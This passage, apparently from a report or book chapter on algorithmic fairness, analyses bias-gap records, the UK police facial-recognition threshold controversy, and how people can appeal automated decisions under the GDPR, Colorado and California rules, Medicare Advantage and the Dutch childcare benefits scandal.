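| Suspected cause | The target includes past refusals, and staff may have refused group B too readily. Nobody has checked this yet |
| People affected | About 3,600 honest claimants a year in group B, 1,800 more than at group A's rate |
| Owner | The head of advance payments, by name, who can change the threshold or switch the model off |
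| Decision | Stop using the model for requests under £200. Have a second team re-examine 300 past refusals from each group |
| Re-test | 1 February 2027, or before any change to the model or threshold |

The lower end of the ratio's interval is 1.6, which is above the office's limit, so the possibility that the gap is due to chance is a weak reason to delay. The number of people affected is based on an assumed 18,000 honest requests a year from group B. The owner can judge the stakes better from this number than from the ratio, because a ratio of two could mean that two people are affected or 20,000.

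The suspected cause should stay labelled as a suspicion until someone tests it, or the next manager may read it as a finding and retrain the model unnecessarily. The person who owns the gap needs the power to act, which the analyst who ran the test usually lacks. A re-test date matters because the result describes one version of the model at one setting, which is also why New York's audits expire.

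### Model cards, impact assessments, registers and incident reports

Organisations already write several documents that look like gap records but have other purposes. (Datasheets, covered earlier, describe the data.)

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its intended use, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards in 2019, wanted them to give results for each group and for combinations of groups. Some developers also publish longer system cards, which cover a whole product. Reuel and colleagues point out that organisations choosing a model commonly rely on the results in these documents instead of running their own tests. But a developer writes the card before knowing who will use the model, so the card can't name the person at a benefits office who has to deal with a gap.

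In an impact assessment, an organisation considers whom a system might harm, usually before it starts using the system. British Transport Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which assesses the force's own use of the technology, lists characteristics such as disability and neurodiversity, with questions about whether there might be an impact and why. It also has columns for the person responsible, a deadline and progress, much like a gap record. But staff can fill in such a form based on what they expect, without measuring anything.

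Outsiders can see from a public register which systems an organisation uses and what for. Entries vary a lot in how much they include about groups. The UK entry for the advances model includes group results, while Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check leaves out the pilot results.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of these reports, has an entry on the UK police's face-search software that reprints a Guardian story, *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). The story gives error rates by ethnicity only because a laboratory had measured them. Incident reports are a poor way to find gaps made up of many small harms. If a model delays thousands of payments by a day, mostly for one group, each delay may seem too minor to report.

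### What the owner can decide

If the interval is wide or the cause is unclear, the owner can collect more data. That made sense for the lung-cancer model that had only 28 cancer scans from Black participants. But an owner can also use this to put off a decision, so the record should state how many more cases the organisation needs and by when.

Changing the threshold is quick and doesn't require a new model, but it exchanges one kind of error for another and may open a different gap. The owner can instead limit the system to cases where it has tested well. An employer whose tool fails for warehouse jobs but passes for office jobs could keep it for the office jobs.

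Adding a human check reduces the number of people harmed but, like a higher threshold, may not change the ratio between groups. It also depends on reviewers being willing to disagree with the software, and the doctors in the care-management study left most of the software's gap between groups in place.

Warning the people who use a system takes little effort, but it helps only if they can act on the warning. DWP could tell its staff that flags are less often right for claimants aged 55 to 65, but this would achieve little because the staff don't know which requests the model flagged.

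The owner can also withdraw the system, permanently or until it is fixed. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. Whether withdrawal helps depends on what replaces the system, as Amsterdam found when it went back to its caseworkers.

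Finally, the owner can accept the gap and give reasons. This is reasonable when the gap follows from real differences in need, or when every alternative is worse for the people affected. The reasons should include who is worse off as a result and which alternatives the owner rejected, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether the owner accepted the gap or ignored it.

### Testing the police's face search

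The UK police have faced most of these choices over a single gap. When they have a photo of an unknown suspect, for example from CCTV, they can search it against about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software returns a list of similar faces, and officers decide whether to follow any of them up. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). (The Home Office is the ministry responsible for the police.)

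A false match harms someone who has a custody photo on file and may become a suspect because they resemble the person in the search photo.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the software, which comes from Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory used photos of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, who had consented to the tests. It compared these photos with about 180,000 real custody photos, split equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. The database contained another photo of the same person in 3,513 searches and didn't in 3,914.

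The software scores how similar two faces are, and can be set to return only faces that score above a threshold. With no threshold, it put the right person at the top of the list in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if the suspect isn't in the database. The table shows how the results change with the threshold. False matches are the share of searches for someone not in the database that still returned at least one face.

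| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right person found** | | | | | |
| Everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 95.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| **False matches** | | | | | |
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
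| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black people returned a false match in 5.5% of cases, compared with 0.04% for White people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a test by ethnicity alone would have hidden that the problem was mostly among Black women. Women and people under 42 also had significantly higher false-match rates than men and older people.

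The direction of these gaps is very clear, but their size is uncertain. The test included only 60 Black women, and their rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, given the margin of error. The White rate seems to come from a single person, since its standard error is as large as the rate. These figures are therefore too imprecise to support a claim that the software is exactly 137 times worse for Black people than for White people.

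At a threshold of 0.90, the false matches disappeared for everyone, which closed that gap. But the software then missed 8% of the people it should have found, and the rate for Black men was 17%. This is clearly better for strangers who would have been wrongly suspected, but victims of crime may object to the missed matches.

The mix of people the police search for also affects who gets wrongly listed, and in the laboratory's examples it could matter more than the algorithm's bias. One example used a threshold of 0.70 and assumed that the search photos had the same mix of people as recent arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the false top matches, while white men made up about 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false top matches. Real searches would give different numbers because the actual database does not hold equal numbers from each group.

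The test was also easier for the software than police work is. The test photos were mostly clear, whereas CCTV images often aren't. The real database is about a hundred times larger, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike.

### A threshold raised, then lowered

The Home Office published these results on 4 December 2025, but police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the story from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

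Even earlier, in 2022, the Home Office tested a new version of the search algorithm. It returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but it also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied by race. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

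The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads from a tactic that used to work. The share of searches that returned a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. According to the council's documents, the change "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

This complaint deserves consideration, because a search that finds nobody can leave a rapist unidentified. But the drop in leads doesn't measure how many correct matches the police lost. On the laboratory's clear photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have lost only about 7% of the correct matches, while in real use the share of searches with a potential match fell by three-quarters. Real photos may score much lower than the test photos, in which case many of the missing leads were correct, or most of the missing leads may have pointed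 to the wrong people. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the council could have found out by following up a few hundred of the matches that the higher threshold removed.

A setting in between might also have worked. At 0.85, the software still found 97.4% of the right people, and the false-match rate for Black women was about an eighth of what it was at 0.80. The laboratory judged the remaining gaps too small to be statistically significant.

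The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use. The Home Office's summary puts the share of correct matches at the police's operational setting at over 99%. The laboratory's results show a share that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police were using a threshold in that range. The summary also describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but at those thresholds the circumstances would include any search for a person who has no custody photo.

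### Who was not told

The ICO, the data-protection regulator, learned about the bias in late November 2025, 14 months after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing because the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police about how they used data. She asked the Home Office to clarify the matter urgently.

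The elected commissioners who oversee police forces similarly objected that nobody had told the affected communities about failures that officials had known about for some time. The commissioners knew of nobody the bias had harmed, but called this "more by luck than design", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

The evidence that nobody was harmed is weak. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. A person who is questioned and then ruled out may never learn that software suggested them as a match.

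### The Home Office's reasons

The Home Office gave two main reasons for keeping the software in use. The first was that people make the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the result, and both must look for other evidence before acting. After the test, the police reissued the guidance and training on these checks.

The laboratory did not test whether the checks correct the bias, and there is reason to doubt that they fully do. The software picks the most similar faces out of millions, so the wrong candidates it returns will tend to look like the suspect. A human reviewer is most likely to make the same mistake in those cases.

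The second reason was that a better algorithm was coming, which the Home Office had bought from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same 401 people. The new software scores faces on a different scale, and at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 it found the right person every time and made no false matches, so there was no gap between any groups. The sample was small, but the lowest score for a true match was well above the highest score for a false one, which makes the result more reassuring.

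Outside that range, gaps reappeared. At a threshold of 7,727, the new algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. At 2,010, the false-match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although this difference could be due to chance. Scores also depend on photo quality, and the laboratory warns that users may have to adjust the threshold for poorer images. A force that lowered the threshold to get more leads from blurred CCTV could bring back the old problem, even with the new software.

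In December 2025, the Home Office expected to start using the new algorithm in 2026, but by November 2026 it had moved the date to 2027. Its announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), calls the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test supports this for clear photos and a well-chosen threshold, but it doesn't show that the algorithm will be unbiased on the photos police actually search with.

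### The November 2026 inspection

The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check whether the human safeguards worked. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, not evidence, and that some acted on matches without enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users searched with blurred photos or photos of several people.

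This largely undermines the Home Office's first reason. The checks may stop most false matches, but the police cannot rely on them to cancel out a known bias if some of the people checking misunderstand what a match is. Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on facial recognition, replied that the police remained committed to using it responsibly and that he was pleased the inspectors had recognised its possibilities.

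CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, says the inspectors also found that officers did not always log their searches and that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. If the 74% figure is right and measures the same thing as the earlier figures, the police were still using a setting much closer to the old threshold (56%) than to the stricter one (14%).

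The regulator had already audited five police forces and listed clear record-keeping and checks for accuracy and bias among the areas that needed improvement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

The government plans a law that would require independent bias testing and set up a watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable and whether the watchdog will have enough money. For gaps like this one, the law would also need to require anyone who discovers a bias to tell the watchdog promptly. Mandatory testing would not have helped the regulator in 2024,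 because the Home Office had commissioned a test but didn't pass on the result.

### How complete are published records?

The face-search report is unusually thorough for a published record. It gives results for each combination of gender and ethnicity at five thresholds, with standard errors for the main comparisons. Few developers of general-purpose models publish anything comparable, and outsiders do most of the detailed work on bias. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, outsiders alone produced 211 of the 248 sources from after a model's release.

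The survey's interviews with developers suggest that companies report so little because they gave social-impact reporting low priority unless it helped to sell the product or a rule required it. Outsiders can supply some of the missing information by testing a finished model, but only the developer can authoritatively report where the training data came from. The survey's searches ended in October 2025, so its results can't show whether the system cards of 2026 are any better.

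Rules can force more disclosure, but governments can repeal them. From January 2025, US certification rules required makers of electronic health-record software to give hospitals standard information about the predictive tools they supply, including how the developer had assessed fairness. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing that requirement as part of a wider deregulation. A hospital that wants results by group would be wise to require them in its contract with the vendor, because the contract would still apply if the rule were repealed.

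### Do records provide cover or create legal risk?

Critics of this kind of documentation worry that it lets an organisation look responsible without changing anything. A company could record every gap, assign each one to a junior employee, mark them all "accepted" and show the file to anyone who asks. The face-search case partly supports this concern. The police had test results, equality assessments and internal documents about the bias, but they kept using the old threshold.

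Lawyers worry about the opposite, that a record will be used against the organisation. If an employer writes down that its tool rejects too many Black applicants and then does nothing, a court may take the entry as proof that the employer knew. The damage to the police also came largely from their own documents, which showed that they had found a remedy and abandoned it.

Not recording a gap offers less legal protection than it seems to. British public authorities have a legal duty to consider equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. Under US law, adverse impact can make an employer liable even if it never intended to discriminate, so not knowing about a gap is no defence. Companies still have reason to fear lawsuits, and that fear can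 lead them not to test at all. Regulators could reduce the fear by treating an organisation that finds a gap, reports it and acts on it more leniently than one that never checked.

The usual reply to both objections is that no one is responsible for a gap that hasn't been recorded. That is a good argument when nobody has noticed the gap. No one at Amsterdam's welfare office had the job of helping the full-time parents whom Smart Check wrongly flagged, because no one had recorded them as a group. The argument is weaker when several organisations share a system. The Home Office bought the face-search software, the NPCC set the threshold, and dozens of forces ran the searches, so each could say that another was responsible.

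A record is therefore more useful if people outside the organisation can read it. An outsider filling in the invented entry's fields for the face-search software could now get the groups, the metric and the interval from the laboratory's report, but not the threshold in use, the number of people affected or the name of the person accountable for the gap.

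## Giving people a way to appeal

People the system has already refused need a way to appeal, because a gap record may lead an organisation to change its system but does not reverse past refusals.

Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan because the bank has recorded her income as £18,000. If the bank tells her this, it has explained the decision. If it adds that she would have qualified with £23,000, it has offered what researchers call recourse, which is advice on what she could change to get a better result next time. In offering recourse, the bank assumes that the refusal was right. But she may actually earn £25,000, and the bank may have copied an old figure. If so, she has nothing to change, and somebody at the bank needs to correct the record and decide again.

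An appeal also differs from routine human review, in which an employee checks a case before the decision takes effect. DWP staff review every advance request that the model flags, but the claimant takes no part and so can't tell them if the file is wrong.

### One refusal, from notice to report

Suppose a benefits office refuses a claimant a £300 advance because its system still lists a job she left in March. A working appeal would have seven steps.

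1. Notice. The office tells her that it refused the advance and that an automated system contributed. Otherwise she may assume that someone looked carefully at her case.
2. Reasons. She needs to know that the office thinks she is still employed. Draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) give examples of how specific a reason must be. A reference to the organisation's internal standards would be too vague, while "credit score and length of employment" would be enough. If a risk score was a main reason, the organisation would have to disclose the score.
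3. Access to the data. She sees the entry about the job and where it came from. The Colorado draft would require organisations to name every source, including the original one behind a data broker. If she corrects only the office's copy, the next update from the same source may restore the mistake.
4. A reviewer who can reverse the decision. This person looks at her final payslip as well as the system's output, and has the authority to pay her.
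5. A deadline. She asked for an advance because she couldn't wait, so a correct answer in two months is of little use. Medicare Advantage insurers, which run private plans within the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, have 30 days to decide a standard appeal about future care. They have 72 hours if waiting could endanger the patient.
6. A remedy. The office pays the £300, corrects the record and withdraws any fraud warning it has passed to other agencies.
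7. A report back. The office logs the reversal, its cause and the model version, and sends them to the people who run its group tests. If the same source has supplied outdated jobs for 200 other claimants, the office can fix those cases without waiting for 200 more appeals.

A weakness early in the appeal process can make the later steps useless. Even a fair and powerful reviewer can't help a claimant who never finds out which job the office has on file.

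### Which evidence can overturn a decision?

Companies often explain a refusal with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result, such as "you would have got the loan with £5,000 more income". Counterfactuals are easy to produce and understand, but two papers from 2026 conclude that they are not enough to help people contest decisions.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) starts from the decision-maker's own standards. Let *y* be 1 if a loan applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. A bank would ideally approve her exactly when *y* = 1, but it can't observe *y* in advance. It could approve her if *p*(*x*) > τ, where *p*(*x*) is the true probability of repayment for people with her characteristics *x*, and τ is the bank's threshold. In practice it has only a model's estimate of that probability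 and a record of her characteristics that may contain errors.

A refusal can therefore go wrong in three places, each with its own kind of evidence.

| What went wrong | Evidence that could show it | What she needs from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has the wrong facts about her | Her true details, if they would change the result | Her recorded data, and a chance to run the model on corrected data |
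| The model misjudges people with her characteristics | Equally good models that disagree about her | The share of those models that would approve her |
| She is an exception that the recorded facts can't reveal | Relevant facts that the model never considered | A way to submit them |

The second kind of evidence, predictive multiplicity, arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start it. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers for the same person. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 40 would approve the applicant while 60 would refuse her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the smaller share is a lower bound on the chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about a person.

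That is a good reason to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal than the paper suggests. The bound applies to a model picked at random. If refusal is the right answer, the 60 models that refuse her are all correct, and the bank's model may be one of them.

Counterfactuals and similar explanations are less useful, because they can reveal only that the model makes an error on a similar case. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This is odd enough to suggest a fault, but the model could be wrong about the larger loan and right about the one she requested.

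Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and ask only for the first. By this standard, some counterfactuals are very useful. If an applicant learns that she would have been offered an interview had she been white, she has good grounds to demand a review, even if other changes would also have got her the interview.

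It is hard to choose the right counterfactual. A rejected applicant might be told that a PhD would have helped, which could be true but useless for an appeal. The employer also has a motive to choose an explanation that doesn't expose a fault. Checking every possibility means checking combinations of characteristics, because a Black woman might be accepted if she were a white man but not if she were a white woman or a Black man. The number of combinations grows quickly, from three for two protected characteristics to 31 for five, even if each characteristic can change in only one way.

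Huang and Grote would therefore let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker to help. In their example, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegans often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. To contest the prediction, he would have to know about both iron and his illness, and see the connection. Huang and Grote would limit the questions because unlimited access could let someone copy the model or extract private information from it.

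The papers also make different assumptions about the organisation. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a bank wants to follow its own standards and will change its decision when given good evidence. Huang and Grote assume that the two sides are opponents, which is a safer assumption when a reversal would cost the organisation money. Discrimination is central to Huang and Grote's argument, but Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set it aside.

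Both papers recommend showing people their own data. Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debts incorrectly. She might discover the error if she happened to get a counterfactual about her debts, but it would be far simpler for the bank to show her the record. Neither paper tests its proposals on people making real appeals. An organisation could still sensibly combine the proposals by granting a review on fairly weak evidence and leaving the reviewer to gather whatever is needed for a reversal.

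### The right to contest in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

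In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case involved a person whose loan application a bank had turned down. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, had argued, as other agencies did, that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to banks. Without the ruling, an applicant could be left with no explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency didn't have to.

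A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

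The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Both papers consider this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, inadequate on its own for contesting a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues go further than the two rulings, saying that the GDPR arguably entitles people to more, including limited access to the model and information about how often equally good models disagree.

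Article 22 doesn't cover decisions in which an employee genuinely weighs the case, a large gap that Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. But it doesn't give them a right to have the decision reviewed, and because the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before then.

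Governments have also been loosening the older rule. A 2025 act in the UK lets organisations automate more decisions but keeps people's right to contest them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing automated decisions for contracts even where a human could have made them.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies much more on the people affected to find mistakes. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and public benefits.

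An organisation must tell people that it uses an automated system. If the system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must explain the decision and the system's role within 30 days. The person can then ask the organisation to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and look at the available primary evidence rather than simply default to the system's output.

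An organisation has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law doesn't define that phrase, so an employer might argue that it can't afford to reconsider thousands of rejected applications. The right to correct data excludes predictions and scores, so an applicant can correct her employment history but can't demand that the employer change the score it calculated from that history.

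The law exempts most insurers and health organisations, except when they hire staff. It also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a model like DWP's or Amsterdam's, even though it includes public benefits. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, criticises these exemptions in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, and also objects that only the attorney general can enforce the new rights. People can still sue under existing discrimination law.

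The details may change before January. The attorney general published a revised draft of the rules on 6 October and said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce wants more certainty. In Jordan Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), it asks the state to start the duties at least 12 months after the final rules or, failing that, to phase them in. The delay would give businesses time to train reviewers, but people would go without reviews for another year. A lawsuit by xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late November, however, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* (2026) that he still expected the law to start on time.

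California's rules take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they generally require a business either to let people opt out of the automated decision or to offer an appeal to someone who can overturn it. This right is stronger than Colorado's but covers fewer decisions, because it applies only to larger or data-heavy businesses and only when no human is meaningfully involved. In Colorado, an employer can owe an explanation even when the tool only assists its recruiters.

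### Appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers

Some of the best figures on appeals come from health insurance in the United States. Medicare Advantage insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that these insurers fully or partly denied 6.4% of approval requests in 2023, or 3.2 million. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

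About 374,000 denials were appealed, and about 306,000 of those were reversed. The other 2.9 million denials stood, most of them because nobody appealed.

The four-fifths reversal rate on appeal can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and doctors often add documents that were missing from the first request. The US health department's inspector general examined a sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share had applied in 2023, about 416,000 denials would have been wrong. These totals don't show how many of those were among the 306,000 reversals.

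The figures also don't separate denials that involved AI from those that didn't. The best-known dispute is about nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued in 2023, alleging that the company used the tool to cut off care and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. A federal judge let part of the case go ahead in 2025.

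A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its process. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish that a model caused the increase, since the company could have changed its policies or its instructions to staff. Testing whether a model was responsible would require comparing denials and reversals with and without the tool for similar patients.

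### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents could appeal decisions about their childcare allowance, but appeals failed for years. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which pays the allowance, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far too much, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. Some lost their homes. The tax authority also selected applications for checks using a risk model, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

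Parents could file an objection with the authority and then go to court, but this process failed at several steps. Many never learned what they were supposed to have done wrong. The authority gave some of them incomplete or heavily blacked-out files, and it withheld relevant documents from judges. In 2017, the national ombudsman investigated the cases of about 230 families and found that the authority had stopped their payments without good evidence and taken far too long to answer their objections.

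The courts had the power to reverse these decisions but seldom used it. The authority interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this interpretation until October 2019. Even a parent with the complete file and a good lawyer could lose because of the rule itself. The Council later acknowledged that it should have changed its position earlier.

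The authority also had a chance to learn from the cases. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly towards the same group of families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament saw the memo only in 2020. A parliamentary committee concluded that December that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

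Much of the damage in the scandal came from a harsh rule and from staff who treated whole groups of parents as suspects, although the scandal is sometimes described as the work of a racist algorithm. A perfectly fair model would have sent a different mix of parents into the same process.

### How appeals can create a gap

Even an appeals process that works can help one group more than another. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups qualify for a benefit, and a system wrongly refuses 100 in each. Of those refused, 30 people in group A appeal and win, compared with only 10 in group B.

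| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused at first | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Appealed and won | 30 | 10 |
| Still wrongly refused | 70 (7%) | 90 (9%) |

The system treated the groups equally, but the outcomes after appeals are unequal. A tester who looked only at the model's output would miss this gap. The appeals left 40 people better off and nobody worse off, so abolishing them to restore equality would be levelling down. The office should instead find out why fewer people in group B won their appeals.

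The office has to count appeals as well as reversals to see where the problem lies. If 60 people in group A and 20 in group B appeal, and half win in each group, the problem lies before the review, and the office could provide clearer letters, translations or help with the form. If 60 people appeal in each group, but 30 win in group A and 10 in group B, the office should examine its reviewers and check whether members of group B could get the documents they needed.

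Reversals can also be misleading evidence about the model. In this example, an analyst who used reversals to count the model's errors would find 30 for group A and 10 for group B, and might conclude that the model was three times as bad for group A. If the office then retrained the model on the corrected records, 70 wrong refusals would remain in group A's data and 90 in group B's, so the new model could learn a bias that the old one didn't have.

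The office can avoid this by re-examining a random sample of unappealed refusals from both groups in the same way. Appeals still help show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. One claimant's payslip may reveal a faulty data source that a group test would miss.

### Can individuals expose a group pattern?

Critics object that appeals put the burden on the wrong person. Someone who has just lost a benefit must find the mistake, gather evidence and argue with the organisation that made it. She probably can't tell whether the mistake is part of a pattern. A rejected job applicant, for example, doesn't know how the employer treated everyone else, or whether the same vendor's models rejected her elsewhere.

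Appeals can also miss a group pattern. As Huang and Grote point out, one person's counterfactual doesn't show that the system discriminates against a whole group. Conversely, an individual appeal can find no mistake even when there is a gap between groups, as in the double-booking example, where the clinic's model used distance correctly for every patient.

People can share the work of appealing by complaining as a group. In the Dutch scandal, the lawyer Eva González Pérez represented many parents who had used the same childminding agency, so she could see that the authority had treated them all alike, which individual parents had little chance of noticing. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after employers using its screening tools rejected him more than 100 times. In 2025 a federal judge let his age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action that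 other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The GDPR also lets people authorise non-profit organisations to complain for them. These routes can force an organisation to hand over data that no individual would get, but they are slow and can't begin until someone suspects a pattern.

With automatic review, people don't have to ask for their refusals to be checked. If the office in the example reviewed every refusal and caught half of the wrong ones in each group, 50 errors would remain in each, or 100 in total, compared with 160 under voluntary appeals. Reviewers would have much more work, because they would also have to check all the correct refusals, and they might start approving the system's output by habit. An office with limited staff could start with the refusals that do the most harm, or those with scores close to the threshold.

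Medicare Advantage already makes part of the appeals process automatic. When an insurer rejects a patient's appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. This helps people who have begun an appeal, but not the much larger number who never do.

The easiest response is to count appeals by group, which turns individual complaints into evidence about a pattern. The office should record refusals, appeals, reversals and waiting times for each group, along with the results of the random checks on refusals that nobody appealed. Colorado's law doesn't require this. It requires organisations to keep records for three years and the attorney general to report on enforcement, so the state could learn how many companies it warned without learning who won their appeals.

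A 2024 US rule required Medicare Advantage insurers to publish how often they approved requests, denied them, and approved them after an appeal, with separate figures for disabled and low-income members. In November 2025, the agency that runs Medicare proposed dropping the requirement.
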